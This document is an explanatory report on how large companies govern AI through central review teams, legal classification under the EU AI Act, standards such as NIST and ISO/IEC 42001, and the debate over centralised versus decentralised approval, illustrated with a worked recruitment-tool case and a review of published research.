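Salesforce's Office of Ethical and Humane Use guides how the company designs and develops its products, and writes policies on how customers may use them. It takes product and policy questions to executive leaders "for review and approval", according to Salesforce's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025). An AI Trust Council of executives from security, engineering, legal and other departments meets every two weeks to speed up decisions about AI products. A separate advisory council meets quarterly and includes outside academics, people from civil society and frontline employees. The advisory council guides the office's recommendations but does not make the final decision.

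Salesforce's review process has standard steps for registering a proposal, sorting it by risk, reviewing and testing it, and adding safeguards. Salesforce says it reviewed more than 370 internal uses of AI and more than 240 AI features for customers before deployment in its 2026 financial year. Its *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report* gives a similar total of over 600 reviews but describes them all as reviews of "AI products and features". If the first account is right, most of the reviews covered internal uses.

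Executive leaders at Salesforce can stop a release. The ethics office can recommend stopping one, but Salesforce does not describe it as having a veto. The company's best-known refusal is its decision not to develop facial recognition, which followed a 2017 review of accuracy, bias and privacy. The ethics office did not yet exist, so the decision is evidence that Salesforce's leaders will turn down a technology, but not of how much influence the office has.

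### Consulting work for clients

Consulting firms have to review systems that other companies will own. If a retailer asked BCG for a tool to rank job applicants, BCG would put the project through the same risk review as its internal projects and, because it is high-risk, send it to its council of senior executives.

A consulting firm's central team has most influence before the firm signs a contract. At that point, BCG could refuse the retailer's project or make safeguards a condition of accepting it. After handing over the finished tool, BCG could stop the retailer from using it only if the contract gave BCG that right. The retailer could also take a rejected project to another firm.

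Technology companies do similar work. Nearly 30% of Microsoft's sensitive-use cases in the year to June 2026 were systems it was building for particular customers. About 21% of those were in healthcare and life sciences and 10% in financial services.

### The legal work

A central team first needs an inventory of the company's AI systems. Microsoft's Deployer Chapter, its new set of rules for using other companies' AI applications, requires teams to record each application's intended uses, operating context and known limitations in a central registry. An inventory based only on new proposals will be incomplete, because suppliers add AI to software a company already has. For example, an update might add a ranking function to a recruitment system from 2022 without anybody in the company proposing an AI project.

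The team then works out the company's legal role. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A company that builds a tool for its own staff is usually both. A deployer can also become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on it or substantially modifying it. If a consulting firm builds a tool and a client puts it into use under the client's name, the client may be the provider, even though it wrote none of the code.

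The role matters because providers of high-risk systems have much heavier duties than deployers. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's life, check their data, assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and write technical documentation and keep it for ten years. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. A large company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

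The next step is to classify the system. The Act bans a few practices, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems and requires openness about some others, such as chatbots. It imposes few duties on most remaining systems. The high-risk list includes credit scoring as well as recruitment. A system on the list can fall outside the high-risk class if it does only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type, but this exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

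The Act's rules for listed high-risk uses were originally due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
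| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay gives companies 16 more months to prepare their recruitment systems, but discrimination and data protection law already apply to those systems. The delay also supports the case for central legal work, since one team can follow such changes and tell every department which deadlines have moved.

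Finally, the team records who classified a system and why, which version was tested, what the tests found, who accepted the remaining risk and what happened after launch. A regulator has less reason to believe a record written only after a complaint.

### What NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 ask for

The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It has four functions:

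- Govern: set policies, assign responsibilities and keep an inventory of AI systems.
- Map: work out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
- Measure: test the system and track the risks.
- Manage: decide whether to proceed, reduce the most important risks and be able to switch the system off.

Microsoft organises its own work under these headings and adds a central review before release. Under the framework, an organisation's leaders should take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, but they do not have to set up a central team, and NIST does not certify anyone for following the framework.

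ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI, and companies can be certified as meeting it. A company decides which parts of its business the standard will cover. It then sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, and chooses safeguards. It must compare these safeguards with the standard's list of 38 controls and justify leaving any out. It must also audit itself, have top management review the results, and correct any problems. Outside auditors check all this before a certification body issues the certificate, which normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

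A certificate gives customers some assurance without each having to inspect the company. In an article for the OECD, a member of Salesforce's ethics office says common frameworks from NIST and ISO let businesses demonstrate their security programmes at scale, and wants the same for AI governance. Salesforce now has ISO/IEC 42001 certification for its AI platform, its Agentforce agents and the AI features in its messaging service, Slack.

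The certificate covers the management system and does not show that a particular product is accurate, fair or safe. For a tool that ranks job applicants, auditors might check that the company has a procedure for bias tests and followed it, but they would not normally repeat the tests or decide how much bias is acceptable. The certificate does not apply to departments outside its scope, and it does not prove compliance with the AI Act, which has its own requirements and its own assessment of each high-risk system.

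### From request to monitoring: a tool that ranks job applicants

Both NIST and ISO leave companies to decide who does what. In *AI Governance in Large-Scale Organizations*, Engel and Duske (2025) used existing research and interviews with nine AI governance leaders at multinational organisations to produce a RACI matrix. This table lists each task and shows who is responsible for doing it, who is accountable for the result, whom to consult and whom to inform. They conclude that top executives should be accountable centrally, while specialists in different parts of the organisation are responsible for the work. The interviews show how people who lead such programmes divide the work, but not whether this division produces safer systems.

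This invented case applies that division to a European retailer with a hub-and-spoke structure. The personnel department wants to buy a tool that scores applications for shop jobs. A typical vacancy attracts 200 applications, but recruiters have time to read only 30.

At intake, a named member of the personnel department registers the tool and describes how recruiters will use it. If recruiters read only the top 30 applications, the other 170 people have no chance of a job, even though the supplier says that the tool only ranks people and rejects nobody. The central team's intake manager accepts the description as complete only after the department has added this effect.

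**Classification.** A lawyer in the central team classifies the retailer as a deployer because it will use the supplier's product unmodified and under the supplier's name. The tool is high-risk, and the exception for narrow tasks does not apply because the tool profiles applicants. The supplier also offers a module that judges applicants' enthusiasm from their faces in video interviews. Since February 2025, the Act has banned most systems that infer emotions in the workplace, and the Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment. The lawyer rejects the module, and the head of personnel cannot overrule the lawyer.

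The head of personnel is responsible for the impact assessment, with help from specialists in data protection, employment law and security. The Act requires some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights, but not most private employers that use recruitment tools. Data protection law will probably require a separate assessment, and the retailer's internal rules require a broader one. The staff ask who might lose out, such as parents with career gaps, disabled applicants and people writing in a second language. The central team's reviewer either approves the assessment or sends it back to the department.

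A data scientist from the central team tests the tool on 1,200 old applications, 800 from men and 400 from women. The tool shortlists 240 of the men (30%) and 84 of the women (21%), a ratio of 0.70. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. EU law sets no such number, but the retailer chose 0.80 as its own minimum before the test, so the data scientist decides that the tool has failed.

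The supplier finds that the tool marks people down for career gaps and removes that factor. In a second test, the tool shortlists 28% of men (224) and 25% of women (100), a ratio of 0.89. It now passes on this measure, but it could still be poor at finding good shop workers. Comparing its choices with recruiters' past choices would not show whether it is, because the recruiters may have been biased in the same way, so the data scientist asks experienced shop managers to judge a sample of applications without seeing names or scores.

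The central team sets conditions for the department's use of the tool. Recruiters must read ten randomly chosen low-ranked applications for each vacancy. The department must tell applicants and workers' representatives about the tool, keep its logs and have the tool retested before installing any update that changes the scoring. The head of personnel can accept these conditions or drop the project.

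The chief risk officer makes the final decision on approval after reading the assessment, the test results and any objections. She approves a six-month trial in one country and records which risks remain and why she accepts them. In Engel and Duske's terms, she is accountable, while the lawyer, the data scientist and the personnel staff are responsible for their parts of the work.

**Monitoring.** The personnel department checks the shortlisting rates every month and sends them to the central team. Either the head of personnel or the central team can suspend the tool at once, but only the chief risk officer can allow it to restart. If the retailer has reason to think the tool presents a serious risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend the tool and inform the supplier and the authorities.

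In the first month, the department fills 50 vacancies, and recruiters read 500 low-ranked applications and find 40 people, or 8%, whom they would have interviewed. The tool ranked 8,500 applicants too low for the normal shortlist, so it probably excluded about 680 suitable people. The head of personnel can have recruiters read more applications for each vacancy. If she wants to keep the tool as it is, she must take the figures to the chief risk officer, who decides whether the trial continues.

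## The case for leaving decisions with the people who build and use the systems

Critics of central AI teams make two main objections. A team that reviews requests from the whole company will eventually have a queue, and it may choose the wrong projects because its members do not do the work they are making decisions about. Each problem makes the other worse. For example, a reviewer who has never worked in a hotel has to ask the hotel's staff more questions, which lengthens the queue, and a reviewer with 40 open requests has little time to learn how a hotel works.

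A blog post, tianpan.co's *When the AI Center of Excellence Becomes the Bottleneck*, describes engineers who wait six weeks to change a prompt because the central team reviews every edit, and product teams who meanwhile work through personal accounts that the central team cannot see. The post names no company and offers no evidence, but the mathematics of queues supports part of its argument.

### How the queue forms

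Suppose a central team can review ten requests a week on average, and requests arrive at random. Some weeks bring five and others bring fifteen. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for the average number of weeks from request to decision:

1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are both measured in requests per week. The formula assumes that review times also vary at random, that the team handles requests in the order they arrive, and that arrivals stay below capacity.

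| Requests per week | Share of the team's time in use | Average time to a decision | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.8 | 98% | 5 weeks | 49 |

When requests rise from eight a week to 9.8, the workload grows by less than a quarter but the wait becomes ten times as long. This happens because reviewers cannot use idle time from a quiet week to review requests that arrive in a later, busy one. Suppose four extra requests arrive after a staff conference. A team that normally receives eight requests a week can review two more, so it clears the extra four in about two weeks. A team that receives 9.8 can review only 0.2 more and needs about 20 weeks.

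Under the same assumptions, if requests take two weeks on average, about one in 20 takes more than six weeks. If a committee that meets every fortnight must confirm each decision, requests wait another week on average for the next meeting.

A two-week wait for review adds little to a six-month project, but it is a long delay for someone who wants to reword a prompt, which might take an afternoon. People usually improve prompts by trying one version after another, so five edits with a separate review for each would mean ten weeks of waiting.

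The company could hire more reviewers. If that raises capacity from 10 to 11 requests a week, the wait when 9.5 requests arrive each week falls from two weeks to about two-thirds of a week. But if requests then rise to 10.5 a week, the wait is two weeks again. The blog post argues that this will keep happening, because review capacity grows only with the size of the central team, while demand grows with every department that adopts AI. This argument assumes that each reviewer's output stays the same, but software could speed up reviews.

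### Letting low-risk requests skip the queue

A company can also send fewer requests to the central team. Suppose it lets 60% of the 9.5 weekly requests go ahead without review because they are low-risk. The remaining 3.8 a week are the harder cases, so suppose the team can now review only five a week. The average wait for a reviewed request is then 1 ÷ (5 − 3.8), or about 0.8 weeks.

This works even though the easy requests took up little of the team's time, because a small reduction in work shortens the queue a lot when a team is close to its limit. The remaining cases still fill 76% of its time, compared with 95% before.

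How much a fast lane helps depends on how hard the remaining cases are. If the team can review only four of them a week, it is busy 95% of the time again and the wait is five weeks. If it can review fewer than 3.8, the queue grows indefinitely. A company therefore needs to know how long its difficult reviews take before it can estimate the benefit.

Sorting requests by risk can also go wrong. At 5.7 a week, nearly 300 requests a year would skip review. If the company wrongly rated 2% of them as low-risk, about six projects a year would go ahead without the review they needed. The central team could catch some of these by checking a random sample afterwards.

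The queue is therefore a strong reason not to send every request to one team, but a weaker reason not to have a central team at all. In a hub-and-spoke structure, departments already settle routine cases themselves.

### From delay to shadow AI

An employee waiting for approval can open a public chatbot on a phone in seconds. Critics therefore think slow central review causes shadow AI, the use of unapproved tools.

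The most detailed independent evidence from 2026 is *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, by Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They interviewed 32 executives and managers at 27 organisations that run communications, energy and water services. Interviewees at 26 of the 27 said that shadow AI was common, and one estimated that 80% or 90% of staff used it. The exception was an organisation that had blocked unapproved tools soon after ChatGPT became popular.

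Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft reports and emails, look up regulations and get help with code. A few had built their own systems for searching company documents, which became known only when they wanted to share them. Nobody reported unapproved agents.

Several interviewees linked staff use of public chatbots to slow decisions. One said that an organisation with five-year planning cycles could not take advantage of a new technology in time. Approved tools also cost money that nobody had budgeted for. Some organisations tolerated public chatbots until they could offer their own. At one, staff were already using ChatGPT when the first policies appeared, and many carried on.

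Most of these delays came from buying tools and writing policies, and the interviewees said much less about queues for project review. The interviews are good evidence that staff do not wait for permission, but not that a faster review team would have changed what staff did. Shadow AI also continued in several organisations after they introduced approved tools, particularly where staff found those tools less capable.

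Waiting for approval did not cause all of the unapproved use. Software suppliers switched on AI features in products the organisation had already approved, and employees tried them before anyone had assessed the risks. Administrators with the right to install software sometimes did so without asking.

The interviewees knew of no major incident, but staff had uploaded engineering drawings, regulatory submissions and, in one case, code that contained personal information, which was a breach of privacy. One organisation's monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Senior people may not know everything their staff do, so the problem could be larger.

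Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) covers 1,816 people in legal, tax, compliance and finance work in 62 countries. It found that 34% used AI tools their organisation had not approved, rising to 41% among those who thought their organisation was moving too slowly on AI. The difference is in the direction critics would expect, but it is small. It is also weak evidence that slowness causes unapproved use, because people who are keen on AI may be more likely both to complain about slowness and to use unapproved tools.

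Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to these professions, and Legal Tech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026) notes that the findings closely match the company's marketing. In an article about the survey, Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals 2026* (2026), the company also blames frustration with the quality of approved tools, which a shorter approval queue would not fix.

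Other surveys suggest further reasons. When Microsoft asked UK employees why they used unapproved tools, 41% said they were used to them from their private lives, and 28% said their company offered no approved alternative. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reports a TrustedTech survey in which 65% of decision-makers used shadow AI, compared with 31% of employees below them. Decision-makers can presumably get requests approved fastest, so slow approval is unlikely to explain why they use it so much more.

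The blog post claims that the stricter the central gate, the less control a company has over its actual use of AI. Many of the Australian interviewees similarly feared that a ban would push staff onto personal devices, where the organisation could neither see what they were doing nor talk to them about it. One remarked that anybody can photograph a screen. The organisation that blocked tools early may be a counterexample, although it would struggle to detect use on private phones.

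Most of the organisations preferred to monitor use, train staff and provide an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot. Some used the monitoring to find out which tools people wanted. A central team can do all of this without approving each use. Faster approval would probably reduce shadow AI somewhat, and improving the approved tools might reduce it more.

### What a central team may not know

The second objection would apply even if a central team answered every request the same day. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Moving Beyond Islands of Experimentation to AI Everywhere*, Joshi, Buche and Sadler (2023) describe how ten large, long-established companies organised their AI work. At one conglomerate, the central team built a model for the hotel business that predicted what guests would spend, so that front-line staff could offer the right guests better rooms, spa packages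 or entertainment.

The model worked technically and the hotel's chief executive supported it, but the project failed because staff could not fit the predictions into how they worked and made decisions. The head of the central team said its data scientists had not understood the business well enough to ask good questions or put the right information into the model. The team concluded that its data scientists needed to specialise in hospitality, mining or fisheries instead of working as generalists at headquarters.

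That remedy changes who the specialists are and what they know, but it does not necessarily let the hotel approve its own projects. A large US grocery group did give its business units ownership of AI projects, after finding that they were far better than the AI and analytics leaders at getting the IT department to make improvements. This advantage came as much from the units' influence within the company as from their knowledge of the work.

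### Three design experiments

Jung and colleagues investigated whether people who build AI products could take a larger part in choosing which ones to build. They ran three "design experiments", in which researchers learn about a problem by making something and seeing how people respond, rather than by running a controlled trial.

In the first, the researchers collected existing methods for choosing among many options. One gives each group member votes to distribute, another scores every option against a baseline, and a third uses 13 factors taken from 195 industrial product projects. The researchers decided that their own method should let people from different disciplines compare 10 to 20 ideas side by side within two hours.

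The second experiment produced the materials. The researchers ran 13 formal pilot tests. In the early ones a team could spend an hour on a single idea, so the researchers gave the discussion more structure and made a facilitator responsible for keeping it moving. The final method begins with a concept card for each idea. The card sets out what the system does, what data it needs, and who pays for it, uses it, runs it and is affected by it. Each person then rates the idea alone. A colour-coded chart shows where the ratings differ, and the team discusses those points before placing the idea on the chart of risk against benefit.

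The third experiment was the trial with 15 professionals in four teams. All had at least two years' experience of developing AI products, and six were user-experience designers. The others included business strategists, engineers, a product manager and two data scientists, both of whom were in the same team. The invitation did not mention ethics, so it is unlikely that the study mainly attracted people who already cared about it. The four teams pretended to work for an education company and assessed six ideas:

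- a system that grades teachers using classroom video, test scores, students' evaluations and a score for commitment to the school community
- a career adviser that considers a student's skills and interests and the job market
- an assistant that answers beginners' programming questions without giving them the solution
- a system that grades high-school essays and explains the grades
- an exam monitor that tracks students' faces, eyes, posture and lips for signs of cheating
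- an app with which middle-school children create illustrated stories

The teams rejected the teacher-grading system and the exam monitor for several reasons. They expected teachers to oppose the grading system. They also thought its data could be biased, it would probably not perform well enough, and it would cost more to run than it was worth. School administrators might benefit from it, but teachers, who would neither buy nor use it, could lose their jobs because of its mistakes. The teams decided this risk outweighed the money the system might earn.

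The exam monitor raised similar problems. Participants doubted software could reliably recognise cheating, since nervous behaviour varies with a student's cultural background and people disagree about what counts as cheating. Collecting the data would be expensive and invade students' privacy, and a false accusation could damage a student's relationship with the school. Some participants liked that the system could cover many classrooms and would leave the final judgement to a person.

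The teams generally put the career adviser and the programming assistant in the low-risk, high-benefit part of the chart, but they worried that the career adviser might repeat old biases about gender, race and class, and that the programming assistant might take paid work from student tutors. Participants also questioned what the programming assistant would add for students who already used ChatGPT.

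The teams also tried to improve weak ideas. One participant suggested turning the essay grader into a tool for exam preparation, and another wanted it to show teachers comparable essays instead of giving grades. Almost all such changes were to the customer or the purpose rather than the technology. A central team that can only accept or reject a finished proposal may miss these improvements.

The four teams' agreement is encouraging, but the researchers drew on a database of AI incidents to write the high-risk ideas, so two such ideas were probably easy to reject. Agreement on borderline cases would have been more impressive.

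The study's participants were new to each other and to educational technology. They also had not devised the ideas they were judging, and people may be less critical of their own. The experiment suggests that a mixed group of product professionals can weigh risk and benefit together, but it did not test whether people who know the work make better choices than a central team.

### Who chooses projects now

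After the exercise, the researchers asked participants how their own organisations chose projects. Most had no part in decisions about new products or services and were involved only in small improvements to existing ones. In larger organisations, senior managers made the main decisions. Start-up teams often dropped ideas they could not turn into a basic working product within a few days.

Some participants felt that their company wanted AI for its own sake. They also described executives who believed enough effort would solve any technical problem, and so dismissed doubts about whether a system was possible. People in all four workshops had similar complaints, and the few who helped choose projects said that boards and investors often overrode them. Jung and colleagues cite earlier research that rated only 3% of executives at S&P 500 companies as knowledgeable about AI. They suggest that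 the people who know least about AI's technical problems and possible harms may have the most say in how companies use it.

Fifteen people's accounts of their employers cannot show how common this is, and the researchers did not interview the executives. Executives may also know things that product staff do not, such as a coming change in strategy or a major customer's request. Even so, the accounts fit BCG's finding that most chief executives say they have the final word on AI.

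This evidence counts more against executives than against central AI teams. Jung and colleagues describe a central team that includes both AI practitioners and experts in the relevant business, and such a team could know far more about a proposal than the chief executive does. The objection is strongest where the central team only staffs projects that senior managers have already picked. It applies more to PwC's advice that top management should choose the priority areas than to BCG's plan, in which business units identify priorities from the start.

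The researchers disclose funding from the university centre that PwC sponsors, and from the US National Science Foundation and others, and say the opinions are their own. Their main recommendation, to give product staff more say in choosing projects, does not obviously help PwC's business.

### What business units did with central rules

The case for leaving decisions with business units depends partly on what those units do when they can decide for themselves. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, studied a multinational with more than 50 business units in retail, hospitality and other industries. They do not name the company, but five of the nine authors work for LVMH, a luxury goods group, and the other four are at Stanford University.

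Each unit had its own data systems and development process, and decided which AI systems to build and use. The company had issued a charter on responsible AI with principles such as fairness, privacy and explainability. It formally applied to every unit, and each unit had to work out for itself how to comply. In 2024, the company was still developing a way to check compliance centrally.

The assessment ran from June 2024 to May 2025. The company selected high-risk or frequently used systems, including ones that recommended products, forecast sales and chose audiences for advertising. The researchers examined these in batches, covering nine topics such as reliability, fairness and accountability. They collected written answers, interviewed central staff and people in the units, and read policies and technical documents. They did not inspect code or data or test any system, so their findings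 concern how people managed AI rather than how well or fairly the systems worked. They also left out AI the company bought from suppliers.

The units followed the charter very unevenly. Some tested their models for fairness, while others measured only performance. The quality of documentation varied with a team's expertise and resources, and with how important or risky the team thought the system was. The central rules' influence in a unit depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether somebody there promoted the rules.

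Many of the difficulties arose because teams were unsure what the rules required. The company had central tools for testing fairness and explaining models' results, but teams did not know which measures mattered for their system, and often nobody could tell them. Teams often had no single route for escalating a high-risk project. When something went wrong after launch, a unit might deal with it alone, so other units learned nothing from it.

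These findings weaken the case for leaving everything to the units, since people who knew their work well still applied safeguards inconsistently. They also weaken the case for a central office that only publishes principles. They do not show whether central approval would have worked better, because the company did not require it. The units were also not fully independent in practice, because the group had helped develop more than half of the AI systems they used.

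In response, the researchers propose the Adaptive Responsible AI Governance framework, or ARGO, a federated model with three layers.

| Layer | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Shared foundation | Minimum rules for every unit, document templates, basic legal guidance, a checklist for identifying high-risk uses, and clear responsibilities |
| Central advice and tools | Training, tests for fairness and explainability, simple reporting, and a way for units to report tools that do not work for them |
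| Local implementation | Each unit applies the tools, monitors its systems, carries out its own reviews and reports incidents |

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues want companies to put visibility before control. Head office should know where the company uses AI, who evaluates it and how, without prescribing every step. Every unit would have to document its models and record where its data came from, but could otherwise choose the tools that suited its systems and level of risk.

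Two of their observations support this design. Units seemed to follow rules more consistently when somebody was clearly responsible for them, and teams were more likely to use a tool if it was already part of the software they worked with. But the researchers have not reported a trial of the framework, and it leaves open who could refuse a high-risk project that a unit wanted to pursue.

### From scattered projects to a federation

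Joshi and colleagues studied ten companies that had three to eight years of AI experience. Projects generally began in small, separate teams, which the researchers call islands of experimentation. The companies then created a central team, and a few later moved to a federation, in which a central group runs shared systems and business units employ their own specialists.

Companies first moved towards centralisation in response to real losses. A pharmaceutical company had built a tool that suggested the next best step for its sales staff. The tool launched successfully in one country, but the company was so decentralised that an attempt to introduce it in another failed. The company abandoned the tool because it had too few users to justify its cost. By contrast, a central team at Securitas, a security company, combined incident reports with weather, population and map data to predict burglaries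 and other incidents, which let clients schedule guards better. The company's chief information officer at the time said this would have been impossible without a centralised approach, because it needed so much data and such specialised staff.

Once a central team had succeeded, it no longer had to go from department to department looking for projects. It had a backlog, and departments competed for its time. They also resented paying for a team they had not asked for, particularly when its work might take several years to produce a return.

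Central teams and business units can also have different incentives. Rímac, a Peruvian insurance company, gave its central team a target of $15 million in additional gross profit in a year. The business unit that had to use the models had no such target and did not prioritise them, so the team fell short. In 2022, Rímac gave the units a share of the same targets. Moving decisions to the units would not have solved this problem by itself, because a unit with no reason to use a model can ignore its own specialists as easily as a central team.

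In a federation, each unit pays for its own specialists, who often report to both the head of the unit and a technology leader. At Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, the central group provides the computing platform and a shared data store, and the units use them to build products. The central group also looks for local products that other units could use without rebuilding them, such as a model that identifies audiences for advertising.

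Federations can also fragment as units adopt different tools and methods. When Rímac's health insurance unit began hiring its own specialists, the head of the central team and three senior project leaders took part in the unit's management meetings. The company also trained the new specialists and set limits on their work.

The study describes a plausible sequence, but a sample of ten market leaders is not enough to show that other companies should follow it. Only a few had reached the federation stage, and the researchers did not compare these companies' results with those of similar companies that stayed centralised. The examples also mostly involve older kinds of AI, and a department that can adapt a general-purpose model may not need to spend as long in the central stage.

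### What still divides the two sides

Supporters of central teams accept much of this. Martin and colleagues at BCG want business units to take over projects before the hub becomes a bottleneck. They object only to starting with the business units in charge, because that fragments a company's efforts. The pharmaceutical company's abandoned tool is an example of this.

The critics would still keep some functions central. The blog post recommends that a central team manage contracts with AI suppliers, lessons from incidents and shared testing software. It also says a central team is the right way to start, when few people in the company understand AI.

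Part of the remaining disagreement is about when the central team should give up control, and who decides. BCG leaves the judgement to the company's leaders. The blog post recommends that the central team's charter state from the first day when its role will change, for example once a certain number of teams have launched AI features and can test them without help. A fixed condition would protect units from a central team that never considers them ready. That danger is real because, according to BCG, the leaders of AI hubs are often candidates to become chief executive, which could give them a reason to hold on to a large and visible operation. However, a team can launch several features without learning to recognise a dangerous one.

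It may be too late for many companies to make the orderly start that BCG recommends. Some of the Australian interviewees believed that most employees in their own organisations were using AI before a central team existed. Where this happens, the team has to bring existing habits under control, and a long queue will make that harder.

The two sides also differ on who should approve each use. The blog post proposes leaving this to the product teams and building the company's rules into shared software, so that the approved route is also the quickest. Supporters of central review want a second opinion on high-risk cases from people who do not gain from the project. Part of the dispute is about who is harmed by a mistake. A five-week wait affects the department itself, while a bad approval may harm customers or job applicants who had no say in the decision.

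Software can settle some of these cases without a committee, for example by blocking unapproved models or stopping teams from sending customers' personal data to an outside supplier. People still have to decide how many suitable applicants a recruitment tool may wrongly exclude. The personnel department knows the jobs and the applicants best, but it also wants to save its recruiters' time.

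## The objection that central teams lack power over the products they review

Critics of responsible-AI offices say that the offices' reviews of risky projects matter little because project teams usually don't have to act on them. The company that wants to sell the product also pays the reviewers. The reviewers seldom have a veto, so a product manager can launch against their advice. Senior executives set the launch date and judge the product manager by whether the team meets it.

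Suppose a reviewer discovers, two weeks before launch, that a voice assistant misunderstands older customers twice as often as younger ones. Fixing this would require new recordings and take two months. If the reviewer can refuse approval, the launch waits, but if she can only advise, she has to persuade a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date. If she fails, she must decide whether to go over his head.

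*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out. The figure does not measure how often recommendations are ignored, because an auditor with one ignored recommendation counts the same as an auditor with fifty.

### What 161 studies report

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, reviewing 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Five of its nine authors are at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. They know the field well, but they were partly assessing their own work and their employer's industry.

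They started with 45 papers they already knew and searched four computer science databases for terms such as "fairness", "harm" and "red teaming". They then searched databases from other disciplines, often checking only the first 300 results for each query, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to August 2025 that reported research with people who work on AI in industry, but left out those that only tested a tool or covered only government staff, academics or users.

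Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews (with an average of 27 participants), 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Some used more than one of these methods. Only two ran controlled experiments, and only three observed people at work while asking them about it. The literature therefore mostly records what practitioners say about their jobs. Most of those practitioners work in the United States or Europe, and most of the studies concern older kinds of AI rather than generative models.

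Deng and colleagues found a clear change over time. In studies from before 2023, responsible-AI work usually depended on individual advocates. Developers came across biases by chance, or tested for them only after an outsider had complained. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe dedicated jobs, such as ethics specialist and policy analyst, and regular procedures for testing and documentation. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Vaast, whose work they cite, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they had also noticed companies taking AI ethics more seriously.

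More than 120 of the papers in the review, about three-quarters, report that companies often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff who review products have to work within timetables and budgets that the product teams set, so they may have time for only a superficial test. When engineers are scarce, managers assign them to building models first. Staff who argue for a delay meet resistance from senior leaders, and some of their colleagues avoid responsible-AI work because other jobs get more support. Start-ups have even less time and money for this work than large firms.

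That count is of papers, not companies, and people who feel ignored may be more willing to give an interview. It also isn't broken down by year, so it cannot show whether the problem has become less common since 2019, though the same complaint appears in cited papers from both 2019 and 2025. The authors' employer gains nothing from this finding, which makes it more credible than the positive finding about formal roles.

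More than 120 papers also report a lack of expertise. Even people whose job is responsible AI often do not understand the tests they use. Some run every fairness measure in a software package and pick whichever results make the system look fair. Giving reviewers a veto would not help if they cannot interpret the test results.

### How ethics staff described their jobs from 2019 to 2023

Three of the earlier interview studies explain how the lack of priority affects daily work. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at well-known technology companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Most were "ethics owners", staff with formal responsibility for ethics across several parts of a company. Nearly all said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed.

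Metcalf and colleagues identify three beliefs that shaped what the ethics owners could do: that talented engineers can solve any problem they turn to, including moral ones; that social problems have technical solutions; and that the market rewards the best products. Ethics owners who wanted cooperation therefore offered checklists and software, which engineers found familiar, and avoided proposals that would cost money. A senior research manager said that when a review looks like a pointless obstacle, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to".

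The researchers also warn that procedures can make people used to risk. They cite Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, which found that NASA's engineers and managers followed their own rules and gradually came to accept evidence of danger as normal. A responsible-AI office could do the same if it approved a slightly worse system each year.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019, most of them in the United States. Fourteen worked alone on responsible AI, and eleven did it voluntarily on top of their official jobs. Their organisations mostly acted after bad publicity or under pressure from regulators. Nobody was sure who was responsible for dealing with a biased system, and managers measured staff by revenue, clicks or new users, which don't rise when somebody prevents harm.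 Some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020.

Rakova and colleagues then presented these findings at a machine learning conference and asked 13 small groups how an imaginary AI company could do better. Several groups wanted people at many levels to have the power to stop a system, including ordinary employees, internal committees, investors and board members. They thought it most important that no other consideration could overrule a decision to stop. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so they were likely to favour strong powers. Giving so many people a veto could also stop a lot of harmless projects.

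Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms. They found that although coworkers were usually friendly, ethics staff struggled to get anything changed, for three reasons.

Companies put product launches first, and teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when there was little time to alter it. Companies also rewarded what they could measure. One intern at a firm that depended on user engagement had to find proof that a harmful feature would cost more money than it earned, and saw nobody do so while he was there. The firms also reorganised constantly. The same intern had three managers in three months, and each change broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on.

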